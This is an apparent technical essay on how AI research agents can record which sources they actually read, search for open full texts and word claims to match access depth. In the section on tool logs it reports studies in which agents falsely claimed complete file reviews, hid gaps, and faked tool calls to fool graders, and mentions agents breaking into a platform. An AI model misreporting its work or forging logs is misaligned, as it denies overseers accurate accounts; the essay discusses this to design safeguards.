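| Title found | Shared words | Different words in total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue light and sleep in adolescent athletes | 3 | 13 | 0.23 |
| Amber glasses and daytime sleep in night-shift nurses: a randomized trial | 9 | 12 | 0.75 |
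| Amber glasses and nighttime sleep in night-shift nurses | 8 | 10 | 0.80 |

The first is clearly a different paper, and the second is the right one with a subtitle. The third is a different study but scores higher than the second, so no threshold on titles alone can accept the right paper and reject the third. The check should also compare the authors and the year.

Identity checks also produce false alarms. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-examined references in AI survey papers that automated verification had failed to match. Of these, 78.5 percent were real papers whose details the software had garbled while extracting text from a PDF, in some cases by cutting off the DOI. Only 5.1 percent were entirely made up. An audit of titles in Munin's collection flagged 22.4 percent of the records that members had uploaded, and 30 to 40 percent of those flags were wrong. When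 titles don't match, the software should mark the identity as unresolved and check again before calling the reference false.

### From a request to an access level

Each of these failures requires a different check, and the order matters because a later check is meaningless if an earlier one fails. A workable procedure has five steps.

1. **Request outcome.** The software records whether the address was dead, refused the request, failed for another reason or returned a page. Only a returned page goes on to the next step. The reason for a failure is worth keeping, since a refused request may succeed in a full browser, while a dead link calls for a search elsewhere.
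2. **Content check.** The software applies the cheap tests for length, redirects and similarity to the site's error page. If a test flags the page, the software loads it in a browser and tests it again.
3. **Completeness check.** The software looks for signs that the text is only part of the work. It can check whether the tool reported a cutoff, whether the text stops in mid-sentence, and whether a research paper has methods, results and a reference list. It can also compare the length of the extracted text with the size of the file.
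4. **Identity check.** The software compares the title, authors and year in the text with those of the work that the agent intends to cite. The result is a match, a mismatch or unresolved.
5. **Assigned level.** The source receives the highest access level that any attempt reached and that passed the other checks. When the evidence is unclear, the software assigns the lower level.

The third step has the weakest support. Its signals are based on common sense, and neither Zhang nor Chen and colleagues tested them on academic papers. This step also distinguishes a journal page with only an abstract from a full article. The 930-character test can't do that because an abstract and the menus around it are often longer than 930 characters.

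The fifth step leans toward caution because if the software labels an abstract as a full paper, every later rule about wording and omission works from a false premise, and the report can mislead a reader without anyone noticing. Labeling a full paper as partial only makes the report somewhat less useful, since the agent leaves out something it could have reported.

For the nurses' trial, the agent starts with a search result snippet, then opens the journal's page, which returns a success code and 2,900 characters of text. The text passes the content check, but it has no methods or results section, so the completeness check classes it as an abstract. The PDF link also returns a success code, but its text is a 410-character prompt for visitors to prove they are human. A full browser gets the same message. Since the title, authors and year match, the agent records the trial's level as "abstract."

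### Munin's outcome codes and reading depth

Munin already does much of this. Researchers in Leipzig released it in October 2026 as free software that works from a research group's own collection of papers. One component takes a reference and a question, finds the document, extracts the full text and answers from all of it at once. If it can't answer, it returns a code for the reason.

| Code | What happened | What happens next |
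|---|---|---|
| Not found | Munin read the document, and the answer isn't there | The result counts as a real negative |
| Extraction failed | Munin found the document but couldn't get text from it, as with some scanned PDFs | Munin logs the file for another attempt |
| Ambiguous | The reference matched several documents | Something has to settle which one is meant, because Munin may not just take the best match |
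| Out of scope | The document is in the collection but outside the part that the user chose to search | Munin tells the user that a wider search would reach it |
| Resolution miss | The document isn't in the collection and Munin can't download it | Munin logs a gap in the collection |

Only the first code gives the user information about the paper. If the software reported all five as "no result," an agent might write that a trial reported no harms when the software had failed to open the file.

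For longer reports, Munin gathers about 100 candidate papers and reads 25 to 30 of them in full. It stores a reading depth with each citation: full text, abstract or snippet. This lets Munin keep a paper at abstract depth instead of discarding it or reading it in full. According to *MuninAI*, the record also helps readers. A report that cites 100 sources overstates the work behind it if the software read only the abstracts of 70, and readers can't tell which 70 without a note at each citation.

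Munin shows that a working assistant can keep a depth record, but neither the paper's main experiments nor its appendix on design decisions measures whether the record reduces misrepresentation. The whole system raised one model's accuracy on 199 literature questions from 39 to 87 percent, and separate experiments tested whether it declines to answer when a paper is missing. The paper doesn't compare the system with and without the depth record.

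Munin's three depths are also coarser than the six access levels used here, and don't cover a paper that the tool cut off halfway or a claim that comes from another author's description. The agent would have to record the truncated paper as full text, which hides the gap, or as an abstract, which understates how much it read.

### A sample access record

The record for the nurses' trial might look like this:

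| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Work cited | Marlow and Okafor (2024), "Amber glasses and daytime sleep in night-shift nurses" |
| Identifier | DOI, copied from search result 4 |
| Attempt 1 | Search snippet, 96 characters |
| Attempt 2 | Journal page: status 200, 2,900 characters, abstract present, no methods or results section |
| Attempt 3 | PDF: status 200, 410 characters, bot check; same result in a full browser |
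| Time of retrieval | December 3, 2026, 14:12 UTC |
| Live page or stored copy | Unknown |
| Identity | Match on title, authors and year |
| Text obtained | Abstract, 1,480 characters, saved with tool result 7 |
| Text that reached the writing model | All 1,480 characters |
| Not obtained | Body of the article |
| Access level | Abstract |
| Proof | Tool result 7 |

The record includes failed attempts so that the agent can work out where to look next and anyone checking the report can see that it tried. It also includes where the identifier came from, which makes an invented DOI easy to spot. Where the tool gives no information, the agent writes "unknown". Munin does the same for missing authors, on the grounds that a model tends to read an empty field as "not applicable" and one explicitly marked as missing as a warning not to guess.

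The saved text is the most important entry. Without it, the recorded level is an unsupported claim, and there is nothing to check the draft against later.

The record needs separate fields for the text obtained and the text that reached the writing model, because many systems split the work between models. In Munin, the model that writes the answer never receives aKfull paper of 15,000 to 35,000 tokens, only a short result from the reading component. An early version summarized passages first, and the summaries dropped numbers needed to answer the questions. When the team replaced the summaries with full text, accuracy rose from 50 to 86 percent. A record that showed only "full text" would have been the same for both versions.

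### Why the level should come from the tool logs

Asking the model what it has read is an unreliable substitute for recording it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service or a check of mathematical proofs. The files fit within every model's input limit, and the researchers instructed the agent to report how it had scoped the review. They then compared each report with the log of what the agent had opened.

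The study used a lenient standard, counting a file as touched if a single line unique to it had reached the agent. Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In 52.8 percent of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5 percent it didn't mention the gap. It disclosed the gap in fewer than one in five. The share of incomplete runs with a misleading report ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna. Within the Claude and GPT families, the more capable models were no more likely to disclose the gaps.

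The team had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent of them, compared with 32.4 percent for agents that had touched every file.

The rates may not carry over to research reports, because the reviews covered local files and Smyth and colleagues designed them to be demanding. Another limitation is that a model judged whether each report was misleading. But an agent with 60 sources and time to open 15 is in a similar situation, and there is little reason to expect it to be more candid.

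Adding a second model to supervise the reading doesn't solve the problem. In a further experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues required the main agent to hand parts of the review to other agents. More runs covered every file, but 83 to 100 percent of the incomplete runs, depending on the model, failed to disclose the gap. A writing agent that relies on a reading agent's account of a paper has the same weakness.

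Software can record what an agent retrieved without asking the agent, because it already has the tool results. Singha Roy and colleagues used logs of these results to count the pages that agents opened. They also found that in 45 of 65 reports, Luna 5.6 had opened none of the pages it cited, which a reader could not have known from the reports alone.

An access record, like any log, can confirm what an agent retrieved but not whether the agent described it correctly. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) gives the example of an agent that tells a user about three emails from Alice concerning a deadline. The user has to trust that the agent queried the mailbox, that the query returned three emails, and that the emails concern the deadline. A log can confirm the first two, but someone has to read the emails to check the third.

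A log must also measure how much text arrived before it deserves more trust than the model, because an agent may open a file and leave most of it unread. In 17.8 percent of the runs where agents opened every file, they read less than half of the lines. If the access level depended only on whether the agent had opened the file, all of these runs would be recorded as full text.

An access record has to be complete. Munin's developers measured how many of the system's statements were supported by the passages it had read, but the log left out two of the retrieval tools, so the check compared the statements with only a fraction of those passages. Munin showed almost no advantage over a simpler system, and the result was the same on two models and in three runs. With the full log, the share of supported statements was 26 to 34 percentage points higher than in the simpler system. The same kind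 of gap in an access record would understate what the agent had read, and the agent would leave out claims it could support.

The agent must also be unable to edit the log. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluation organization METR into agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. Those agents expected a grader to inspect their transcripts. A research agent whose access levels affect its score could face a similar incentive, so the software should write the log somewhere the agent can't reach.

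Even an accurate log shows only that the agent received the text, not whether it used it. When all the evidence for a planted defect had reached an agent, the agent reported the defect only 83.2 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues found that about 60 percent of answers from OpenAI's search tool still described the old version of a page after the tool had fetched the new one.

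## Looking for an open full text

The access record for the nurses' trial stops at "abstract" because the journal's page held no body text and its PDF link led to a bot check. The full text may still be available elsewhere, since authors post manuscripts on preprint servers, universities keep copies in their repositories, and some funders require a free copy in a public archive. The agent searches for such a copy, a step called fallback retrieval, until it finds one or uses up its budget.

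### Where to look, and in what order

Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPSCIVERIFY*, describe a system that checks whether a cited paper supports a claim, so it first has to find the paper. It works from the most precise clue to the vaguest and stops at the first copy that passes its checks. A research agent can follow a similar order, with a few more places to look:

1. Identify the work. The software splits the reference into its DOI, any other identifier, its link and its title. An identifier from an earlier tool result is safer than one that the model wrote.
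2. Query the open-access indexes. Unpaywall takes a DOI and returns the addresses of free, legal copies. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar cover most fields, accept titles as well as DOIs, and often link to a free PDF.
3. Query the repositories. PubMed Central stores biomedical articles as structured text, arXiv holds preprints (mostly in physics, mathematics and computing), and CORE gathers papers from university repositories.
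4. Search the web by title. Sadeghi and colleagues leave this until last. Their prompt tells the model to report that it found nothing rather than guess an address, and to avoid publishers' sites, which tend to block software.
5. Fetch the copy and check it. The copy goes through the same tests of content, completeness and identity as any other page, and the software also notes which version of the paper it is.
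6. Update the access record. Every attempt goes into the record, but the access level rises only if the copy passes. When the time or money set aside for the source runs out, the search stops and the level stays where it was.

Suppose the indexes and repositories have no free copy of the nurses' trial, and the web search finds only a university press release. The software adds the failed attempts to the trial's record and leaves the level at "abstract." It gives the press release its own record, because the release is a different source that describes the trial.

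Sadeghi and colleagues ran their search on the 412 papers cited in SciTance, a set of mostly biomedical claims. The search found what it counted as full text for 333 of them (81 percent), only an abstract for 74, and nothing for five. PubMed Central supplied 253 of the full texts and the web search supplied the other 80. An agent working on history or economics has no archive like PubMed Central, so it would probably find fewer full texts.

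The budget matters because a few searches take much longer than most. Half of the full-text searches finished within two seconds, but one in twenty took longer than 57. The average was 12.5 seconds, so searching for 60 sources one at a time would take over 12 minutes, a large part of a run that typically lasts 5 to 30. Much of the delay comes from the web search and parsing the documents it finds, but without that search the share of papers with full text would have fallen from 81 to 61 percent. A reasonable compromise is to run the quick lookups for every source, several at a time, and use the web search only for sources that support an important claim.

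The system's checks are too loose for an access record. It accepts a search result as the right paper if the result's title contains at least 30 percent of the words in the cited title, ignoring common ones like "and." The title of the nurses' trial has seven words that count. An imaginary paper called "Depression and sleep in night-shift nurses" shares four of them, or 57 percent, so it would pass.

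The published test for full text requires 1,500 characters and rejects documents that open like a correction or retraction notice, but it doesn't compare titles. The journal page for the nurses' trial returned 2,900 characters, so it would count as a full paper. The weak test probably matters little for the structured articles from PubMed Central, but some of the 80 copies from the web search may be abstracts or other papers, so 81 percent is a generous estimate.

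### The free copy may be a different version

A free copy is often an earlier version of the paper. Authors may post a preprint before peer review and the accepted manuscript after it. The accepted manuscript usually differs from the published article only in layout and small corrections, but a preprint can differ in substance. Reviewers may have asked for a new analysis, or the researchers may have recruited more participants since.

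Suppose the search had found a 2023 preprint of the nurses' trial, with 160 nurses and a gain of 31 minutes. An agent that reads the preprint but cites the 2024 article would credit the article with figures it doesn't contain. A later check of the draft against the stored text would miss the error, because the figures match the stored preprint.

The access record therefore needs one field for the work cited and another for the version read, with its date or version number, and the report has to name the version it relies on. Unpaywall and OpenAlex make this easier by labeling many copies as submitted, accepted or published. An agent that has a preprint and the published abstract can also compare the two. If both give 212 nurses and 23 minutes, the preprint's account of the methods is more likely to be true of the published article. If the figures conflict, the agent should attribute anything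 it takes from the preprint's body to the preprint alone.

Existing tools make it easy to confuse versions. *DeepXiv-SDK* (Qian, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepXiv, a service that prepares arXiv papers for agents. The service records the type of source and the time of the last update. But the sample entry in the paper combines text from arXiv with the name of the conference proceedings that later published the work, and its arXiv number doesn't specify a version, so an agent could easily read the preprint and cite the proceedings.

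DeepSciVerify discards correction and retraction notices, which makes sense when the aim is to find the paper's text. A research agent should not count a notice as a copy of the paper either, but it should put the notice in the access record, because a retraction matters more to a reader than any detail in the paper's body.

### How much of the literature an agent can open

The largest indexes hold far more records than full texts. *Ai2 Scholar QA* (Singh, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a free tool from the Allen Institute for AI that answers scientific questions from two indexes, one of abstracts and one of passages from open-access papers. The institute has since built the tool into a larger assistant, Asta, and *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa, 2025) examines Asta's references. OpenScholar, a similar system described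 in *Nature* in 2026, has its own collection.

| Collection | Size | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scholar, all records | Over 225 million papers | *ScholarCatalyst* |
| Asta, abstracts | About 108 million | Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa |
| OpenScholar's benchmark collection | 45 million papers | *ScholarCatalyst* |
| Ai2 Scholar QA, full texts | 11.7 million papers, cut into 285.6 million passages | Singh and colleagues |
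| Asta, full texts | Over 12 million papers | Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa |
| arXiv | Over 3 million papers | *ScholarCatalyst* |
| DeepXiv | 2.95 million arXiv papers, 2.71 million of them divided into sections | Qian and colleagues |

These collections overlap, so their sizes can't be added up. Asta has roughly one full text for every nine abstracts. An agent can open more papers than that ratio suggests, because many free papers are not in the index.

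The shares are higher and vary widely in samples of papers that somebody wanted to read. DeepSciVerify found full text for 81 percent of its mostly biomedical papers, while *Affinage* managed about 46 percent for papers on genes. In computing, *ScholarCatalyst* obtained the text of 94 percent of its 190,896 papers, but most of those came from arXiv, so that share is a poor guide to the field as a whole. The search may explain the gap between the two biomedical figures as much as the papers do, since DeepSciVerify tried more places and accepted almost any long text.

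Reports that draw on a full-text index also mix access levels. Ai2 Scholar QA retrieves up to 256 passages of at most 480 tokens each, along with up to 20 abstracts. It keeps the 50 most relevant, joins each paper's passages to its abstract, and has a model pick out quotations. The writing model can also use the abstracts of papers that the quotations cite. According to Singh and colleagues, readers can often click a citation to see the excerpt behind it. An access record would list most of these sources as partial text, even though the index holds the whole paper.

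### Paying for full text only when a claim needs it

Reading a full text uses many tokens, even when the copy is free. DeepXiv's sample paper has 23,311 tokens, so 60 papers of that length would come to about 1.4 million. An agent can avoid most of this by reading the abstract first and turning to the body only when a claim requires it.

DeepSciVerify applies this rule to one claim at a time. GPT-5.4 reads the claim and the abstract, and decides whether the abstract supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't settle it. If the abstract doesn't settle it, the software retrieves the paper, cuts it into passages and selects the two that are closest in meaning to the claim. GPT-4 then makes the same decision from those passages and the abstract. Sadeghi and colleagues tested the system on 91 claims:

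| Outcome | Claims |
|---|---|
| Abstract settled the claim, correct verdict | 57 |
| Abstract settled the claim, wrong verdict | 4 |
| Full text settled the claim, correct verdict | 13 |
| Still unsettled after the full text, correctly | 9 |
| Still unsettled after the full text, wrongly | 1 |
| Wrong verdict after the full text | 7 |

The system needed the full text for only a third of the claims and got 79 of the 91 right, or about 87 percent. The best model that saw only abstracts got 82 percent right, about four fewer claims. The result is encouraging but far from firm because the test was so small.

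Reading the body corrected 13 verdicts and turned seven right ones wrong, according to SciTance's labels, but some of those seven may be mistakes in the scoring rather than in the reading. SciTance pairs each claim with an abstract and bases its label on that abstract alone. If the body of a paper supports a claim that its abstract doesn't mention, a correct reading of the paper is scored as an error.

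The model that reads the abstract also has to be cautious. On the 565 claims that Sadeghi and colleagues used to develop the system, GPT-5.4 wrongly judged the abstract insufficient for 33 percent of the claims that the abstract supported. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the opposite mistake, treating 34 percent of the claims that the abstract did not settle as supported. An overcautious model makes the agent do some unnecessary reading, but an overconfident one ends the search early and lets an unsupported claim through.

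How the software picks the passages may also matter. When a model chose them by reading through the paper, the score was 83 percent instead of 87. Supplying full text without this division of labor helped some models but not others. GPT-5.4 scored about five points higher than it did with only the abstract, while GPT-4 scored one point lower.

This test checks finished claims, which is close to the design, but it doesn't measure whether an agent that reads selectively writes fewer misrepresentations. It also doesn't address overstated abstracts. The abstract of the nurses' trial supports the claim that amber glasses help nurses sleep longer, so the system would stop before reaching the twelve-week result. An agent needs a second trigger for reading the body, based on how much depends on the claim. If the report's conclusion rests on a trial, the agent should check the trial's main result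 in the body, even when the abstract seems clear.

DeepXiv lets an agent read parts of a paper beyond the abstract without requesting the full text. The agent can first request a header containing the abstract and a list of sections, with a one-sentence summary and token count for each. It can then request a single section or the whole paper. The introduction of the sample paper takes 1,661 tokens, about 7 percent of the total. The agent can also request a preview of the first 10,000 characters, which includes a flag indicating whether the text continues. The agent can use this flag as evidence of truncation in its access record. Many page-fetching tools don't provide such evidence.

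DeepXiv also saves time by preparing papers in advance. Qian and colleagues needed 7.2 seconds per paper to download and convert 1,000 papers in the usual way, while DeepXiv returned a stored, structured paper in under 0.3 seconds on average.

Qian and colleagues tested the effect on answers with 47 complex questions they wrote, such as which method had the best score on a benchmark in the past month. One agent used Google Search and a tool that reads whole pages, and the other used DeepXiv. They report that the DeepXiv agent gave better answers with several models, while using fewer tokens and less time. But the agents differed in search engine as well as reading method. DeepXiv can filter papers by date, author and venue, which is a big advantage for questions about the past month, so the test can't show how much of the improvement came from reading in stages.

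A small language model wrote the section summaries in the header, so an agent that relies on them has read a machine's description of the paper, not its text. In the access record, the agent should list them as a mention in another source, even if they look like part of the paper.

If an agent reads full papers too early, it may gain nothing. *ScholarCatalyst* compared ways of reading during the search itself, on 100 research questions for which the task was to find earlier papers that could inspire a solution. An agent built on GPT-4.1 always saw abstracts. In six variants, it could also read one of the following:

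- the introduction
- the methods
- the reference list
- the introduction and the reference list
- the full paper, up to a length limit
- any one section of its choice

None of the six changed the share of useful papers among the agent's top 20 by more than four percentage points. On questions about a particular subfield, the best variant reached 50 percent, while the search engine alone reached 55. Reading and searching shared a limit of five rounds, so reading left the agent fewer rounds for searching.

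The study attributes this to the agent having more trouble knowing what to search for than understanding a paper it has already found. This fits with the *Dictyostelium* benchmark, where adding body text to the search index did help, because the extra text affected which papers came up. But the agent in *ScholarCatalyst* didn't have to describe the papers, so its result doesn't support writing about them from abstracts. It does suggest that an agent should choose its sources from abstracts and fetch the full text once it knows what it wants to claim about them.

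### Closed papers and the lean toward open ones

Some papers have no open full text. Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026), in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, asked seven research agents to rebuild the evidence in a 2006 review of how calcium binds to troponin C, a protein in heart muscle. Each agent ran five times and could list up to 20 papers published before 2005. The researchers checked every reference by hand. Of the real papers the agents cited, 37 percent were closed. An agent without a subscription is unlikely to have seen more of these than an abstract, a snippet or a description elsewhere.

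The agents also missed many of the 19 papers that supplied the review's data. On average, Claude Opus 4.8 found 54 percent of them, GPT-5.5 found 39 percent, and Edison, an agent built for literature search, found 30 percent. GPT-5.5 extracted 96 percent of the values and experimental conditions correctly when Romanov and colleagues supplied the papers, but recovered 37 percent when it had to find them itself. The instructions differed between the two tests, but such a wide gap suggests that finding and opening the right papers was a much bigger obstacle than understanding them.

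Romanov and colleagues say only that access may have contributed to that gap, and how much is unknown. They could obtain 18 of the 19 papers themselves, so an agent with access to a user's library subscription might do much better than one limited to free copies. Two of the 18 were old papers that existed only as page images, and the software that converted them to text corrupted the exponents. A misread exponent can change a measurement tenfold, so an agent can get a wrong number from a scanned paper even if it is recorded as full text.

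If an agent can't open closed papers, its reports may end up relying on whichever papers are free. There is a hint of this in the troponin study. Of the real papers Edison cited, 91 percent were open, the highest share of any agent. GLM-5.2 came next with 72 percent, then Gemini 3.1 Pro with 67. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which found the most papers on the review's list, had lower open shares than these three. This is consistent with agents missing relevant evidence because they favor open papers. But the agents differ in many other ways, and the study covers only one topic. A better test would check whether agents miss the closed papers on an expert's list more often than the open ones.

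A tool's search method can also favor open-access papers. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa asked Asta ten questions about research metrics, twice each, and recorded what it retrieved. Their counts add up to 4,986 passages and 226 abstracts over the 20 runs. The passages, about 96 percent of the retrieved items, came from open-access papers. Asta can retrieve a closed paper only as an abstract, and in three runs it retrieved no abstracts.

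These counts overstate the effect on the finished reports. One open paper can supply many passages, and Asta can also cite closed papers that the quotations mention. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa studied the number, stability, age, venues and impact of the references, but not how many were open. They found that the same question produced noticeably different references on the second attempt, so measuring the lean would need repeated runs.

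The lean toward open papers could distort a conclusion. Suppose there are ten trials of amber glasses. Six are in open papers, and five of those found a benefit. Four are in closed papers, and only one of those did. An agent that uses only what it can open would write that five out of six trials found a benefit, when the true count is six out of ten. Neither study examines whether open and closed papers differ like this in practice.

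Part of the remedy is for the agent to decide which papers matter from their titles and abstracts before it looks for free copies. If a relevant paper is closed, the agent should keep it and record that it read only the abstract, instead of replacing it with an open paper on a similar topic. In the example, the abstracts of the four closed trials would probably have been enough to correct the count, since abstracts nearly always state a conclusion. The software should also record which papers the agent considered but left out, and why. If the reason is often "no full text," the user can supply the missing papers or treat the conclusion with more caution.

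## Wording claims to match what was read

After searching for full texts, the agent has to write about sources it has read to different depths. It may have read one trial of amber glasses in full, three only as abstracts, and a fifth only as a single line in a review. If it writes "found" for all five, the access records don't help readers. Access-matched wording avoids this by naming the part of the source a claim comes from in the same sentence as the claim.

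### A rule for each access level

The table below turns this idea into a rule. The rule is a judgment informed by the evidence on what abstracts leave out, and nobody appears to have tested whether such a rule reduces misrepresentation.

| Access level | Permitted verbs | Required attribution | Forbidden forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | found, measured, concluded | The authors | The result as a general fact, with no study attached |
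| Partial text | found, measured (only for results in the text obtained) | The authors, and the point where the text breaks off | Any statement about what the whole paper concludes or leaves out |
| Abstract | reports, states, gives | The abstract | "Marlow and Okafor showed"; any detail that the abstract doesn't give |
| Search snippet | mentions, contains | The search excerpt | A guess at the missing half of the sentence |
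| Title and metadata | studied, wrote about | The authors | Any result, even one that the title hints at |
| Mention in another source | states, according to | The work that contains the mention | A citation of the original as if the agent had read it |

Suppose a draft cites the nurses' trial for the sentence "Amber glasses help shift workers sleep longer." The agent would rewrite it differently at each level:

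| Access level | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|
| Full text | Marlow and Okafor found that nurses with amber glasses slept 23 minutes longer per day after four weeks than nurses with clear ones. By week twelve the difference had vanished, and 61 of the 212 nurses had dropped out. |
| Partial text | Marlow and Okafor measured a gain of 23 minutes per day after four weeks. The available text ends before the twelve-week results. |
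| Abstract | The abstract of Marlow and Okafor's trial reports that nurses with amber glasses slept 23 minutes longer per day after four weeks than nurses with clear ones. |
| Search snippet | A search excerpt from Marlow and Okafor's paper mentions 23 minutes of extra sleep per day with amber glasses, but not the comparison group or the duration. |
| Title and metadata | Marlow and Okafor studied amber glasses and daytime sleep in night-shift nurses. |
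| Mention in another source | A review article states that tinted lenses improve sleep in shift workers, and cites Marlow and Okafor. |

Readers learn that the effect wore off only from the full-text version. From the partial-text version, they at least learn that a later result exists, because the methods section describes the follow-up. An agent that has read only the abstract can't warn them of this. The snippet version is barely worth printing, and an agent should normally treat a snippet as a lead to pursue.

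The rule makes reports harder to read. A report with 60 sources, most of them abstracts, would repeat "the abstract reports" dozens of times. The agent can reduce the repetition by grouping sources and writing, for instance, "For the next four trials, only the abstracts were available."

### How one human review does it

Veenstra and Muñoz-Arias followed a similar rule in their review of research on library ebooks. They recorded how much of each source they could read and limited their claims accordingly. When they had only a source's abstract, their protocol was to report what was in it and tell the reader that they had only the abstract. They didn't use a result as evidence if they knew it only from another paper's summary.

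That is stricter than the table above, which lets an agent pass on a secondhand claim if it credits the work that makes the claim. The strict rule is better whenever the agent is counting or weighing evidence. If the agent treated the review article's line about tinted lenses as another trial, it could count the nurses' trial twice. The looser rule is useful when the agent can't get the original and the reader would want to know it exists.

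The main table of the ebook review, on how many titles nobody used, includes only four studies, all of which the two had read in full. One study's figure of 88 percent has a note beside it saying that it is best read as an upper bound. The review also labels weaker kinds of source in the text. For example, it cites a software vendor's help page as documentation that serves only as a record of current practice.

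Veenstra and Muñoz-Arias apply the same caution to their searches, asking readers to take every statement that no study exists as "not located under the protocol." An agent needs this wording too, because a few searches can't show that nobody has run a longer trial of amber glasses.

Readers can't verify whether the two followed the protocol. No sentence in the findings names an abstract as its source, which could mean that they read everything else in full or that they forgot the rule in places. An access label on each reference would have shown which. The paper also doesn't measure whether the protocol prevented errors, so it shows little more than that the rule is workable for two people with 34 references.

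### Naming the source, narrowing the scope, expressing doubt

People use the word "hedging" for several different changes to a sentence. A writer can name the part of the source that was read ("the abstract reports"), narrow the claim to the people and conditions studied ("in nurses, after four weeks"), or express doubt ("may," "suggests"). *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes a checklist for judging summaries that groups dropped hedges, added certainty and lost attribution under certainty calibration, with a separate question for each. Separate questions are sensible because a summary can have one of these faults without the others.

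*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) gives an example. A trial compared aspirin with enoxaparin for preventing blood clots in patients who had a hip or knee replaced because of osteoarthritis. Within 90 days, clots were significantly more common with aspirin. Llama 3.3 wrote that the study "suggests" enoxaparin is more effective after such operations. This names a source and expresses doubt, but it omits the 90 days and the osteoarthritis. Readers also can't tell from "suggests" what the trial left uncertain.

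Hedging a claim is also a poor substitute for attributing it. If an agent has read only the abstract of the nurses' trial and writes that amber glasses "may" help, the reader will think the trial's result was uncertain, when the agent is actually unsure whether the rest of the paper qualifies that result. Participants in *Generics in science communication* (2026) did respond to hedging, taking hedged claims to apply less widely than plain ones. An agent should therefore save "may" for doubts about the finding itself.

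Banning strong verbs is not enough either. *RIGOURATE* (2026), which scores scientific claims for exaggeration, found that as claims became more overstated, words such as "will," "fully" and "exactly" became more common, while verbs such as "show" and "demonstrate" became slightly less common. A rule that only replaced "showed" with "reported" would leave most of that exaggeration in place.

### When the abstract itself overstates

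Accurate attribution can still mislead. Yun and colleagues gave language models a set of cancer abstracts, including one about a trial of an addition to colposcopy, an examination of the cervix. The abstract emphasized women with mildly abnormal test results. Doctors detected precancerous changes in 14.4 percent of these women with the addition and 11.4 percent without it, and the abstract concluded that the increase was clinically meaningful. Across all the women, the rates were 21.8 and 19.9 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

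An agent could write "the abstract reports a clinically meaningful increase in detection," which would be accurate, but a reader would still believe that the addition works. The reader can learn from this wording where the claim came from, but not that it is slanted.

The agent can improve the wording by giving the abstract's figures and the group they apply to, and by presenting the conclusion as the authors' opinion. The sentence would then read: "The abstract reports detection rates of 14.4 and 11.4 percent among women with mildly abnormal results, which the authors consider a meaningful increase." This is still incomplete, but it no longer implies that the result holds for everyone.

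The software can also check an abstract for spin before the agent writes about it. Yun and colleagues tried this by asking models to decide whether an abstract contained spin and then rate the treatment from 0 to 10. With ordinary prompts, models rated treatments an average of 3.38 points higher when the abstract had spin than when it didn't. Checking first reduced the gap to 1.14, not far above the 0.71 found in doctors. For the colposcopy abstract, it lowered GPT-4o Mini's rating from 7 to 4 for the version with spin and from 3 to 2 for the version without it.

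The check was less effective on another 150 abstracts from other fields, for which GPT-4o had written the versions without spin. Telling models the correct answer about spin cut the gap there from 1.99 to 1.05, but giving them their own earlier verdicts made no difference. All these tests measured ratings, so they don't show that an agent would write a more careful sentence.

A spin check might also flag too many sources to be informative. In *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, a model caught every case of spin in a reference set of 60 abstracts and cleared 91 percent of those without spin. It then flagged 296 of 663 psychiatric abstracts, or 45 percent. If nearly half the sources in a report carry the same warning, readers may stop noticing it.

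### Asking models to be accurate

The simplest way to get careful wording would be to ask for it, but this can backfire. Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries of scientific texts from ten models, the newest of them from early 2025. Most were summaries of 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and the rest were of 100 full medical articles. Human coders then checked each original and summary for three signs of a broad conclusion:

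- an unqualified statement about a whole group, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- the present tense, which turns what happened in a sample into what happens in general
- a recommendation to act

The odds of containing a broad conclusion were about twice as high for summaries of abstracts as for the abstracts themselves. The most common change was to widen a claim about a limited group to a whole category. One abstract concluded that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A model turned this into a claim that the drug is "an effective and safe treatment option" for them.

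The coders recorded only whether a summary had a broad conclusion, not whether the conclusion was justified. Some of the changes they counted are small, such as changing "did not increase" to "does not increase." But when experts summarized the same full articles for a medical digest, their summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

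The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion, with and without an instruction to the model not to introduce any inaccuracies. Only 20 of the original abstracts contained one.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
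| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Across all the abstract summaries, the request nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95 percent confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Only the Claude model improved. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who can't stop thinking of a pink elephant after being told not to, but they didn't test this. A simpler explanation is that the request doesn't name the error, and a model may not treat a change of tense or a missing time limit as an inaccuracy.

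Their more specific advice includes setting a model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to 0. This cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76 percent compared with a temperature of 0.7. They also recommend that developers instruct models to report results in the past tense, though they didn't test this. An agent could easily adopt that rule, and the rewritten claims about the nurses' trial already follow it.

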